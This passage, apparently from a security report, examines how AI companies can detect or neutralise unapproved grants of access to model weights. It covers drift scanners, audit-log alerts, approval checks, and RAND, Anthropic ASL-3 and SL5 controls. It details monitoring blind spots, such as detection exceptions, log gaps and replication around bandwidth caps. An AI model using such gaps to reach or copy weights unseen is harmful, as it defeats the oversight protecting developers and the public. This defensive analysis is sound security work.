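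Google no longer offers Security Health Analytics to new customers and directs them to Compliance Manager, which includes most of the same checks. There, a company combines rules into "cloud controls", each with a severity and repair instructions, and groups the controls into frameworks. Google Cloud supplies frameworks for common security standards and one for its own AI agent platform. Customers can also write their own controls by picking a type of resource and writing a logical expression about its properties, according to Google Cloud's *Manage cloud controls*. This works well for a rule like "this bucket must encrypt files with our key", but is awkward for a rule about who can read the bucket, because much of the answer lies in policies on other resources.

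Microsoft's equivalent is Azure Policy. Microsoft says it evaluates a resource when someone creates or updates it, when someone assigns or edits a policy that covers it, and once every 24 hours. Teams can also start a scan themselves, but Microsoft warns that this takes a long time and that some services don't support it. A company can set Azure Policy to record a violation, alter the resource, or refuse the change before it takes effect.

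### Counting only dangerous differences as drift

Some posture scanners also read the repository, so they need a definition of drift. The clearest is in Palo Alto Networks' *IaC Drift Detection scans* (2025), part of the manual for its Cortex Cloud product. Cortex applies its security rules to both the code and the live resource, and reports drift only if the live resource breaks a rule that the code does not.

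| Code | Live resource | Does Cortex report drift? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the rule | Breaks the rule | Yes | Someone makes the weights bucket public in the console |
| Passes | Passes | No | Someone lets `dashboard` read the weights bucket |
| Breaks | Breaks | No | The code makes the bucket public, and so it is |
| Breaks | Passes | No | The code makes the bucket public, and someone closes it in the console |

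A scanner can still report the public bucket in the third row as an ordinary security problem. It just isn't drift.

Palo Alto Networks defines drift this way to separate differences that affect security from "expected operational variance". This is reasonable, because a team with thousands of resources can't investigate each one that someone resized. But the manual overstates what this method can do. It presents the feature as a way to detect console changes that bypass code review and to enforce the principle that all changes go through the repository. Letting `dashboard` read the weights bypasses review, but Cortex reports no drift unless a rule forbids that specific access.

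Cortex also needs a tag or similar identifier to match code with a live resource, and it doesn't evaluate drift for code it can't match. Each rule about code needs a counterpart for live resources to produce a drift alert. For example, a company might write its own rule requiring every code change to the bucket's readers to stay within an approved list. That rule could block bad changes in review for months, but it wouldn't lead to an alert about a change made in the console until someone also wrote a version for live resources.

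### How much noise a severity rating removes

Another way to reduce alerts is to detect every difference first and then rate it. Bhagvanthakur's tool, tfdrift, runs a Terraform plan and rates each change Critical, High, Medium or Low, using more than 60 rules about the type of resource and the attribute that changed. Changes to identity policies, key policies, firewall rules and public access are Critical. Changes to computing capacity or storage encryption are High. Changes to tags and descriptions are Low, and any change that no rule covers is Medium.

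This suits the weights better than Palo Alto's definition does. If someone edits an identity policy that Terraform manages, tfdrift rates the change Critical even if the new policy breaks no security rule. The rating doesn't yet depend on the new value, so removing a reader and adding one can get the same rating. Because tfdrift relies on Terraform to find the differences, it can't rate a role that Terraform doesn't track.

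Bhagvanthakur ran the test on 62 changes in an AWS environment with 847 resources. Besides the 8 security changes, there were 34 automatic adjustments to the number of machines, 11 other operational changes and 9 that affected only metadata.

| Method | Alerts | Security changes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan alone | 62 | 8 of 8 |
| Only changes rated High or Critical | 17 | 7 of 8 |
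| The same, minus a list of expected changes | 12 | 7 of 8 |

Going from 62 alerts to 17 is a 73% reduction. The security change that tfdrift missed, which it rated Medium, was a new runtime (the language version the code runs on) for a Lambda function.

Bhagvanthakur reports that the filter kept 94% of security changes, but 7 of 8 is 87.5%, and no count out of eight gives 94%. The small sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. One more miss would have made the result 75%. Even if the eight changes had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 47% to more than 99%, so the test can't distinguish a filter that loses half of all dangerous changes from one that loses almost none. Bhagvanthakur acknowledges that the figure only indicates a direction. He also chose the changes himself, and none came from an attacker trying to get a low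 rating.

The 73% depends just as much on the mix of changes. Adjustments to the number of machines are easy to filter out, but an account that holds only the weights, their key and a few roles would have hardly any of them, so there would be much less noise to remove. Reviewing every difference there may take so little work that a company doesn't need to filter them and risk losing one.

In the same test, about 80% of the Terraform workspaces (separately managed sets of resources) at first failed to scan because their input variable files were missing. Bhagvanthakur made tfdrift find these files automatically, which raised the success rate to 85%. Roughly one workspace in seven still had no result, and if the weights bucket belonged to one of them, tfdrift would miss any drift in it, whatever its severity rating.

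### When the declared policy is the weakness

The best evidence for checking live permissions by rules comes from a series of thefts in October 2026. Qubole is a data-processing platform that works inside its customers' AWS accounts. Each customer gave Qubole access by creating a role with a trust policy that allowed Qubole's AWS account to assume the role. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) explains that such a policy usually also requires an External ID, a code that the vendor must present with its request.

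Between October 14 and 26, someone used credentials from Qubole's account to assume these roles. Morrow and colleagues, who investigated for the security company Wiz, found that every request they attributed to the intruder included an External ID and succeeded. The intruder then listed the storage buckets each role could reach and downloaded files, in some cases entire buckets. The intruder also collected passwords and keys from the services where the customers stored them.

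The Qubole supply chain attack hit more than a dozen organisations, according to Arghire's *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and *Inside the Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (2026) by Sentra, the data-security company that discovered the campaign. Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole : des accès cloud oubliés exposent les entreprises au vol de données* (2026) reports that many customers had stopped using Qubole but kept the trust policy. In most of the environments that Morrow and colleagues examined, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month.

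Comparing the cloud with the repository would not have helped these companies. If a customer had declared its Qubole role in Terraform, a plan would have proposed no changes because the live role matched the code. A plan would also have missed a role made by hand, because Terraform didn't track it. The attack didn't create any drift either, since Sentra found that the intruder changed and deleted nothing.

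The comparison could even have helped restore the weakness. If an engineer at a former Qubole customer had deleted the old role in the console but left it in the code, the next plan would have included recreating it.

But many security rules would have passed these roles too. Sentra notes that the victims had set up their roles as AWS recommends, each with an External ID. A rule that reported any access from outside the company would have flagged each role on the day the customer created it. The customer wanted Qubole to have access then, so someone would have marked the alert as expected, and that mark would probably have stayed after the contract ended.

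A rule that flags unused roles would have done better. AWS says its access analysis includes a check that reports any role inactive for a number of days the company chooses. Sentra says Qubole's roles had been dormant since the spring, so a 90-day limit would have flagged them before October. Sentra also says that before the attack it had flagged one of them as unused for months but able to reach sensitive data. Sentra sells the product that flagged the role, so it has an interest in this account, but Wiz's finding that most of the roles were idle supports it. The rule would not have protected customers still using Qubole, because their roles were active.

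These were outsiders with a vendor's credentials, and nobody has reported that they took model weights. Still, an AI company could easily have similar roles. It might create a role through a properly reviewed change to give an evaluation contractor access to a weights bucket, then leave the role in the code after the project ends. An insider who knew about the role and had permission to assume it could access the bucket without creating a new grant.

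Declared policies can also be too broad from the start. In applications built from many small cloud functions, developers can write one permission policy that all the functions share. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of such applications, calls these policies inherently too permissive because the functions don't all need the same access, but notes that developers sometimes prefer them anyway and accept the risk. If one function in a training system has to read the weights, a shared policy lets the function that sends status emails read them as well. Comparing declared and live permissions would not catch this, because the cloud matches the code that a reviewer approved.

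### One more employee

Rules are worst at finding the kind of grant that comparison with the repository finds best. For example, an administrator might give a colleague on another team permission to read the weights. No general rule forbids this, and a check for unused access won't report it if the colleague uses the permission.

Some tools exclude this case by design. To set up AWS's external-access check, a company chooses an organisation or account as its "zone of trust". AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the check treats any sharing inside that zone as safe. If the zone is the whole organisation and someone lets another of the company's accounts read the bucket, the check reports nothing. That is sensible for most data, since employees share files all day, but it leaves out privileged insiders, who are the main worry for weights.

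To catch the new reader, the company needs a rule specific to this bucket, which is that the identities able to read the weights must exactly match a fixed list. In the running example, the list contains the training service and two named engineers.

The rule requires the set of identities that can actually read the weights to equal the list, which is stricter than requiring that it contain nobody else. The rule fails when an unapproved identity can read the weights, and also when someone on the list can't. In the second case, the person may have lost access by accident, or the list may be out of date. An outdated entry is dangerous because anyone could restore that person's access later without breaking the rule.

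### What it takes to compute the list of readers

The list is short, but finding out who can read the weights is harder. On AWS, a company would have to:

1. Find every user and role that can read the bucket, once all the policies that apply have been combined.
2. Keep those that can also decrypt with the key.
3. Add every identity that can assume one of those roles, then every identity that can assume one of the newly added roles, and so on until there are no more to add.
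4. Use the company directory to find the people who can sign in as any of these identities.
5. Compare the result with the list.

If a company skips a step, it can miss someone who has read access. For example, the contractor could assume `weights-reader` after joining the on-call rota. The first two steps find only `trainer` and `weights-reader`, which are exactly the roles in the declared policy. The third step finds the `on-call` role, and the fourth finds the contractor. A company that wrote its list in terms of roles and stopped after the second step would wrongly conclude that live permissions matched the policy.

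AWS's internal-access analysis can do the first step but not the second, because it doesn't cover encryption keys. According to AWS, the company has to select the bucket in advance and set up a separate analyser for it. The analysis also doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles combined, a limit that a very large company could exceed.

According to AWS, the tool can also send each new finding to other software, so a company could use it to build a simple version of the rule. The company would review the first findings, archive those that match the list, and alert someone to every later finding. AWS creates a new finding even for a known reader if its permissions change. This would catch `dashboard`, whether the administrator had edited the bucket's policy or the role's.

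Google's Policy Analyzer covers more of the steps. An engineer can run a query for everyone who can read a given bucket, and can have the tool expand groups into their members and trace who can impersonate a service account (Google's identity for programs). The documentation lists several ways in which the answer can be wrong or incomplete:

- The query covers only policies within its scope. Google Cloud explains that a query limited to one project leaves out access granted on the folder or organisation above it, so the company should query the whole organisation.
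- Expansion stops at 1,000 members per group, and Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* says the person running the query needs a separate permission to read group membership.
- Tracing impersonation is optional, and Google Cloud calls it "a very expensive operation" because it sets off many further queries.
- The tool ignores deny policies, so it may list people whom a deny policy blocks.
- It also ignores access control lists, an older way of granting access to individual files and buckets, so it may leave out people who can read the weights.

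Leaving a name off the list is worse than including an extra one, because the missing name could be the thief's, while an extra name takes only a few minutes to check. Google lets companies turn off access control lists for a bucket. One of the standard posture rules checks that they have done so, and in this case that general rule makes the specific one more reliable.

The company also has to recalculate who can read the bucket on a schedule, or after any change to roles, policies or groups that could affect the answer. A rule that runs only when the bucket changes, like the ready-made one in AWS Config, wouldn't run when someone edits the `on-call` role's policy or adds a contractor to a group in the directory, because neither action changes the bucket itself.

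The fixed list is itself a small declared policy. Someone has to write it, a colleague should review changes to it, and the company has to keep it where the administrators it constrains can't edit it alone. The main remaining difference between the two approaches is that the rule compares the list with effective permissions, while Terraform compares each policy's text with its live copy. After Qubole, it would also make sense to give each entry an owner and an expiry date, so that the company has to renew its approvals.

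Even a perfect calculation covers only those who can read the weights when it runs. Like a scheduled Terraform plan, it can miss a grant that someone adds and removes between two runs. It also leaves out any administrator who can't read the weights today but could edit the key's policy and the `dashboard` role's policy to gain access.

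## The case for watching each permission change as it is made

Some security teams watch permission changes as well as the resulting settings, because a scan can miss access that was granted and removed before it ran. If an administrator gives a role access to the weights at 2:10 a.m. and removes it at 2:40, a scan at 3:00 will find nothing wrong. But the administrator had to call AWS to make each change, and AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, has an entry for both calls.

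Every change ends in a call to the provider, whichever tool the administrator uses, so Yang and colleagues built NSync on logs of these calls. Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba have similar logs. Each entry also records who made the call and when, which a comparison of settings alone can't establish.

But the log also includes every approved change, and an entry doesn't record whether anyone reviewed the change. The company has to find that out some other way.

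### Following one grant through the log

Suppose an administrator uses the command line to add `dashboard` to the weights bucket's policy. The CloudTrail entry for that call includes these fields:

| Field | Content for this grant |
|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 02:10:07 |
| `userIdentity` | Role `cloud-admin`, session `moreno` |
| `eventName` | `PutBucketPolicy` |
| `requestParameters` | The bucket's name and its full new policy |
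| `sourceIPAddress` | The network address the call came from |
| `userAgent` | The AWS command-line program |
| `errorCode` | Absent, because the call succeeded |

The entry contains the new policy but not the old one. To tell that `dashboard` was added, monitoring software has to compare the new policy with the previous version, which it can get from an earlier log entry or from AWS Config.

The entry also identifies a role and a session, which may not be enough to identify a person. If several administrators share `cloud-admin`, an investigator may need to find the earlier entry that shows which of them assumed the role. If someone has stolen Moreno's credentials, the log will still show `moreno`. But when an insider makes a grant with their own account, an investigator can find their name in the log within one or two searches.

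When the administrator removes `dashboard` half an hour later, the log records that call too. The two entries show exactly when `dashboard` could read the weights, so investigators know which downloads to look for. Whether the log also covers downloads depends on how the company has set it up.

### Which calls to watch

Monitoring software compares the name of each call with a list of calls that can change permissions. For example, *AWS Sensitive IAM Operations Performed via CloudShell*, a simple rule from the software company Elastic, looks for nine calls, such as creating a role or attaching a policy to one, and reports any that succeed from CloudShell, the command line inside AWS's web console.

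All nine belong to IAM, so that rule would miss the grant to `dashboard`, which went through the storage service. A list for the weights has to cover the storage service, IAM and the key service:

| What the administrator does | Call in the log | Does the entry name the weights bucket? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the bucket's policy | `PutBucketPolicy` | Yes |
| Writes a new inline policy on a role | `PutRolePolicy` | Only if the policy does |
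| Attaches an existing policy to a role | `AttachRolePolicy` | No, only the role and the policy |
| Lets more identities assume `weights-reader` | `UpdateAssumeRolePolicy` | No, only the role |
| Creates a grant on the encryption key | `CreateGrant` | No, only the key |
| Has new files copied to another bucket | `PutBucketReplication` | Yes |

The last row, replication to a bucket in a different AWS account, can have the same effect as a permission change, though it isn't strictly one. An Elastic detection rule republished on detection.fyi reports this replication because someone who can change a bucket's settings could use it to move large amounts of data out quietly.

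As the table shows, software that searches the log for the bucket's name will miss several of the ways to grant access. One remedy is to keep the weights in their own AWS account and alert on every permission change there. Another is to recalculate who can read the weights after each matching call, which takes more computing but also catches indirect paths.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes security benchmarks, has recommendations for two of these areas in its AWS benchmark. Version 4.0.1 recommends an alarm on every change to a storage bucket's policy, since this may shorten the time a sensitive bucket stays too open, according to Tenable's *4.8 Ensure S3 bucket policy changes are monitored*. Version 6.0.0 recommends the same for IAM policies, according to Cloudaware's *5.4 Ensure IAM policy changes are monitored (Manual)*.

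Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v4.0.1 L1.audit* describes a setup in which a company sends its CloudTrail entries to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, and creates a filter that counts entries matching a list of call names. When the count reaches a threshold, an alarm goes out to people subscribed to a notification channel. Because the alarm is based on a count, recipients still have to search the log to find out who changed what.

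A company that followed only these two recommendations would get no alarm for a grant on the encryption key, since a key grant is neither a bucket policy nor an IAM policy. It should also monitor `CreateGrant` and the call that rewrites a key's policy, and check that its IAM filter includes changes to trust policies. Spectral's *Ensure IAM policy changes are monitored* tests whether a company's filter exactly matches the standard text, so it is probably safest to leave the standard filter unchanged and put the extra calls in a second one.

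Companies can easily believe they have these alarms when they don't. Cloudaware lists the IAM recommendation as automated in version 1.5.0 of the benchmark but manual in 2.0.0 and still manual in 6.0.0, so someone has to check it by hand. Tenable notes in both of its entries that its scanner, Nessus, has not performed the check, so a company could run the scan, see no failures and still have no alarm.

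Spectral rates a missing IAM alarm as low risk, and AWS gives a similar rating to a missing alarm for unauthorised calls. These ratings may be low because a missing alarm doesn't expose anything by itself. For the weights, the company should rank a missing alarm much higher, because an alarm could be the only timely sign of a permission granted for only half an hour.

### Tying a change to its approval

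The CIS alarm goes off both when Terraform applies a reviewed change and when an administrator grants access at night. In both cases the log has a `PutBucketPolicy` call with a new policy for the same bucket. If the company changes permissions on most working days, the people who receive the alarms will soon expect them to be harmless.

A company can separate the two by linking each call to a reviewed commit. Suppose that only one deployment pipeline, using a role named `deployer`, is supposed to change permissions in the weights account. For each run, the pipeline saves its Terraform plan and puts the run's number in the session name, such as `run-4812`. A program that reads the log can then check each permission change in four steps:

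1. Look at the caller. If it isn't `deployer`, raise an alert.
2. If it is, take the run number from the session name and find that run in the pipeline's records.
3. Find the commit that the run applied, and confirm that a second person approved it.
4. Compare the change in the log with the one in the saved plan, and raise an alert if they differ.

The night-time grant fails at step 1 because the caller was `cloud-admin`. Step 4 guards against an administrator who finds a way to act as `deployer`. They could use the number of a genuine run, but that run's plan would not include `dashboard`. The check won't catch the grant if a colleague approved adding `dashboard`, since the declared policy then allows it.

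Engineers who change permissions by hand to fix an outage will also set off the alert. In an account that holds only the weights, this should be rare enough for a colleague to confirm each case. Grants on the weights' encryption key are harder to check, because AWS services create and retire them on users' behalf. The company would need a list of the services it expects to do this, and should use the key only for the weights to keep that list short.

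Ready-made rules tend to leave this work to a person. detection.fyi's *AWS EC2 Stop, Start, and User Data Modification Correlation*, which covers changes to the startup scripts of cloud machines, advises analysts to check the caller's identity, any change tickets, and whether the software and network address match known tools. This advice is sound, but the analyst makes these checks after the alert arrives, and a "fix dashboard" ticket doesn't show that anyone approved access to the weights.

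Elastic's rule *AWS Credentials Used from GitHub Actions and Non-CI/CD Infrastructure* automates a small part of the check. It reports an AWS access key used both from GitHub Actions, a service that runs deployment pipelines, and from networks where the pipeline shouldn't be running, which suggests that someone has taken the key out of the pipeline. It would not report an administrator who used their own credentials, and it doesn't verify that the pipeline's change matched a commit.

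Detection rules that aren't linked to approvals need other ways to limit false alarms, and some of these make insiders harder to catch. Elastic has rules on detection.fyi for two of the most useful calls to watch, those that change a role's trust policy and those that attach a customer's own policies to a role. But each rule alerts only the first time it detects a particular user making that change to a particular role. An outsider with stolen credentials will often trigger the alert, because the change is new for that user. If the administrator who normally maintains `weights-reader` lets a friend assume the role, the rule may not alert, because the change isn't new for that administrator.

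Another Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root*, concerns AI agents on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It ignores agents created through an assumed role, because deployment pipelines and engineers who sign in through a staff directory normally work that way. The exception makes sense for a rule that thousands of companies will install. But if a company copied the exception into a rule about the weights, that rule would exclude almost every administrator the company was worried about.

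Elastic notes that its rule for detecting rapid inspection of many buckets can also flag legitimate security software, such as a posture scanner, and tags the rule as noisy. A company using the rule can prevent these alerts by adding an exception for the scanner's role, but it then has to watch who can assume that role.

### Changes outside the AWS log

When a manager adds a contractor to the on-call group, the change happens in the staff directory, which has its own log. CloudTrail shows no sign of it until the contractor uses the access, first by signing in as `on-call` and then perhaps by assuming `weights-reader`.

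The company can also collect the directory's log and raise an alert when someone joins a group that gives access to the weights. To identify those groups, it first has to run the path-tracing calculation that finds everyone able to read the bucket. It also needs a different record of approval, since managers don't change staff rotas through Terraform. The program could check each new member against a list of people cleared for the weights.

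Combining logs from several systems is awkward. Yang and colleagues note that even within one cloud, events can appear in a log out of order. A program might read that `dashboard` lost access before reading that it gained access, and wrongly conclude that `dashboard` still has it. The program should sort entries by the time of the call and allow for late arrivals, although this delays alerts further.

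Logs record actions, so monitoring them won't detect a dangerous grant that someone made before the monitoring began. An alarm for permission changes would not have gone off during the Qubole thefts, because the intruder used existing roles and changed no permissions. It would also miss permissions that widen when AWS adds an operation covered by an existing wildcard.

A log of permission changes can't show who has access now unless the company knows who had access when the log began. The company can work out once who can read the weights, compare the result with the approved list, and then use the log to follow changes. If it repeats the calculation every month or so, it will also find lasting changes that the log missed, and a few are likely. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports that attackers reached production secrets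 in AWS even though some of their calls failed, and warns that gaps in CloudTrail's coverage can affect detection. An administrator might also be able to interfere with the log.

### Alerts that wait for a person

An audit log can reveal much about an intrusion but may leave little time to respond. Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (November 2026) used CloudTrail to reconstruct an AI-run intrusion involving CyberStrikeAI. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru describes CyberStrikeAI as an open-source attack tool that connects AI to more than 100 security programs, and judges that its China-based developer has some ties to the Chinese government. A month before Elastic's report, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) had covered a separate campaign.

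The log recorded activity by eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The burst in Elastic's title averaged one call every 2.5 milliseconds. A team that watched only one account or identity would probably have seen just part of the activity. Elastic could connect the activity across accounts because CloudTrail entries from different accounts share the same fields.

Elastic built two detections to catch the intrusion. Two rules in its collection from around that time look for similar behaviour, though they may not be the same ones. One reports when three or more identities look up which AWS account they belong to from the same network address within ten minutes, because this lookup is a common way to test stolen credentials. The other reports when an identity reads the startup scripts of more than 20 machines in ten minutes, because these scripts often contain passwords.

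Nobody could have interrupted the burst. Even software would have been late, because many detection rules search the log at intervals. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* looks for an identity that makes more than five kinds of exploratory call within ten seconds, but it runs only every five minutes, an interval about 2,000 times as long as the burst.

But the intrusion as a whole lasted 16 days, which is ample time for a person to respond. If someone had investigated an alert on the first day, the speed of any single burst would have mattered much less. A person is too slow only when the intruder can finish the job before the person reads the alert, and other cases from 2026 suggest that this can happen:

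- Underhill (2026), in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, reports on an intrusion that the security company Sysdig observed. The attackers used AI, started with stolen credentials and had full administrator rights in less than ten minutes. They took over 19 identities. Sysdig says the victim had left access keys in public buckets.
- AWS watched an AI agent attack a decoy server in research it published in December. According to Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, the agent picked out the tool that offered cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds and tried the credentials within ten seconds. It then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds, including mapping storage buckets and IAM users.

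An engineer who took 15 minutes to open the alert would have been too late to stop either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers companies guidance on "machine-speed intrusions", so the problem no longer worries only a few researchers.

This strengthens the case for removing an unapproved grant of access to the weights before anyone investigates it. If a permission change fails the approval check, software can immediately remove the grant and end the caller's session, then alert someone.

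The intruders in these cases came from outside and had to explore, which produces the bursts that many of the new rules look for. An administrator already knows which bucket holds the weights and which key encrypts them, and might make two calls, a minute apart, from their usual laptop. Burst rules would miss those calls, but the approval check would report them because neither has a matching commit.

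## The case for limiting what an out-of-band grant can do

Even if software removes an unapproved grant within a minute, the recipient can use it until then. A company could accept that risk for most data, but it can't recall a copy of model weights. Some security researchers therefore focus less on detecting a grant than on making it useless by itself. If reading the weights also requires a second person's approval, a connection from one particular network and a long transfer, an insider who changes one permission gains very little, and the company has time to find out.

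However, the extra barriers must be in place when someone tries to get past them, and most are settings an administrator can change.

### RAND's recommendations

For AI companies, this approach goes back mainly to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND. They listed 38 ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. Several of their recommendations limit what someone can do with any one permission. They recommended that companies keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and harden the interfaces through which programs use a model so that nobody can extract the weights that way. They also recommended confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights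 even while the model is running.

Model weights suit this treatment because they are one very large file, a terabyte or more. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same framework to the know-how behind AI models, which is much harder to contain because a researcher can pass on a training trick in a short conversation.

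### Anthropic's controls of May 2025

The AI developer Anthropic published its own version a year after RAND's report, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, as it had not established that Claude Opus 4 was such a model. The security half, the ASL-3 Security Standard, aimed to protect model weights from most attackers. It came with more than 100 new controls, three of which are directly relevant to out-of-band grants.

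Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This covers the case where an engineer gives their own role read access during an outage and forgets about it. It also makes drift easier to spot, because the list of people who can read the weights should be empty most of the time.

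But a system for requesting access doesn't necessarily stop an administrator from granting it directly. Suppose the company in the running example builds an approval service. An engineer asks for the weights at 2 p.m., a colleague approves, and the service lets the engineer assume `weights-reader` until 6 p.m. That night an administrator adds `dashboard` to the bucket's policy from the command line, bypassing the approval service. AWS enforces both permissions the same way. Anthropic's description covers employees who request access, but not what happens if an administrator edits the permissions instead.

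On AWS, the company can close most of this gap with an account-wide limit on permissions. A resource control policy, set from a separate management account, could deny everyone except `trainer` and `weights-reader` the right to read the bucket or decrypt with its key. If the administrator then added `dashboard` to the bucket's policy, `dashboard` still couldn't read the bucket unless someone who controls the management account helped.

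The ceiling still has to allow `trainer` access at any hour, and no colleague can approve each of its requests. An insider could therefore try to assume the `trainer` role by editing its trust policy, though the ceiling can restrict that too. The insider could also change the code that runs as `trainer` so that it copies the weights somewhere else. The ceiling would allow the read because both the role and the bucket are permitted.

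Anthropic's second control addresses that last route. For repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires additional reviews on some changes, cryptographic signatures on every commit, and a designated team to own the critical parts. Claude helps review routine changes, especially changes to less sensitive files and minor updates to changes that colleagues have already approved. This saves time, but a careful insider might use a minor update after approval to add an extra line. These rules protect the declared policy but do not address out-of-band grants.

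The third control limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this measure preliminary and more specific to weights than the other two, which follow established practice elsewhere. Because weights are so large, copying them over a slow enough connection would take a very long time. An attempt would also create unusual traffic, which security systems could then block. In May 2025 the limits were not yet low enough to make undetected theft very difficult for an attacker who had already broken through most other defences, but Anthropic expected them to reach that level "over time".

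A bandwidth limit works only on traffic that passes through it. By default, an AWS storage bucket accepts requests with valid credentials from any network. If `dashboard` runs outside the training network, it can download the weights directly from Amazon's storage service without using the slow connection. An administrator could also have AWS replicate the files to a bucket in another account without the data crossing the company's network. For the limit to work, the company has to deny requests that don't come through the slow connection and forbid replication, which adds two permission rules that must stay in place.

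The same problem arises wherever another company holds a copy of a model. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and protection against insiders. A grant inside a partner's cloud would bypass Anthropic's own limits, which is another reason to keep the number of copies small, as RAND recommended.

### Which insiders the standard covered

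The ASL-3 Security Standard listed internal employees among the attackers it was meant to withstand, but a footnote excluded many of those best placed to take the weights. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which came from insiders with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. It put state-compromised insiders out of scope, along with "sophisticated" insider risk, which came from insiders who had persistent access to those systems or could request time-limited access.

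Applied to a few members of staff, the definitions give these results:

| Person | Kind of insider risk | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with no access to systems that process weights | Basic | Yes |
| An engineer who can request four hours' access | Sophisticated | No |
| An engineer with permanent access to the training servers | Sophisticated | No |
| An administrator with no access to those systems who could grant it to themselves | Unclear | Unclear |

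An insider counts as "sophisticated" if they can request access and "basic" if they can't, whatever their skill. A brilliant hacker in the sales department is therefore "basic". The standard also doesn't cover the people who go through two-party control. The control would still hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop them. Anthropic says the control makes a thief who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights.

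The definition doesn't settle how to classify the privileged administrator in the last row. Read literally, it depends on access that a person has or can ask for, not on access that they could create. The standard required robust controls against the grant to `dashboard` if Anthropic counted the administrator as basic, but didn't cover that grant if it counted them as sophisticated. The second reading seems more natural, because someone who can create access is at least as dangerous as someone who has to ask for it.

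The standard was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's public change log dates the wide exclusion to May 14, 2025, the same month as the new protections (Anthropic, 2026). Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, but it extended the exclusion to every engineer who could request access, whether or not a foreign government was involved. In its announcement that month, Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

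Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. Its summaries of the 2026 versions describe safety roadmaps, risk reports, outside reviews and revised thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nothing in them suggests that Anthropic has brought sophisticated insiders back into scope.

The log also includes a list of plans from October 2024 that come closer to drift detection than anything in the 2025 report. Anthropic said it intended, without binding itself, to define all new production infrastructure as code, have its security team review infrastructure changes, and audit its cloud environments regularly for misconfiguration. The 2025 report confirms the security review but doesn't mention defining infrastructure as code. Neither document describes a check that compares live permissions with the reviewed ones. Anthropic may well run such a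 check, since it published only a selection of its controls.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, is writing a standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels. In the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Unlike ASL-3, the draft counts insiders as threats, including those who work with model weights.

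This approach relies on physical separation much more than on permissions. A company would keep its most important models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility and open only to systems that must use the weights directly, such as those that train or run a model. Staff would have to test and sign all code before it could run there, and nobody could open an interactive coding session.

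Hardware would cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want this cap to prevent theft of model weights even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attempt. The cap can do this only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. Where they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues recommend other controls. Their draft doesn't yet specify any rates. Transfers too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

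Operations on the weights or their encryption keys would need two authorised people, at least one from the most heavily vetted group of staff. The draft suggests enforcing this by splitting a secret between them. This is stronger than an approval service because an administrator doesn't get the other person's half by editing a permission.

In such a building, the grant to `dashboard` would be nearly useless, because the dashboard would run outside the enclave with no path to the stored weights. If the administrator moved it inside, its code would need a signature, and anything it read could leave only through the capped connection.

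The draft has much less on how anyone would learn of the grant. Its access control section covers dual authorisation and screening incoming data for hidden attacks. Its configuration management section contains only one control, a list of software allowed to run. Neither section requires a company to monitor permission changes or compare live permissions with approved ones.

The draft probably omits monitoring because of its scope rather than a belief that monitoring is unnecessary. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and included only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They say that most controls from existing high-security baselines will also be necessary, and the catalogue already has one for monitoring changes to configuration settings. For now, though, a company that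 followed only the draft would have very strong barriers and no stated way to find out that someone had altered one.

An organisation could also leave permission changes out of its two-person rule, because the draft lets each one decide which privileged commands need a second person, with an emphasis on operations involving weights and keys. Editing the trust policy of a role that can read the weights should require a second person just as much as reading them does, but it looks like routine administration and is easy to forget.

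### Limits can drift too

Outside a purpose-built facility, nearly every limit is a setting in some system, and an administrator can weaken it as easily as they can grant access.

| Limit | Where the setting is | A change that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval | Ceiling in the management account | Adding `dashboard` to the exempt roles |
| Automatic expiry | Approval service | Extending access from four hours to a year |
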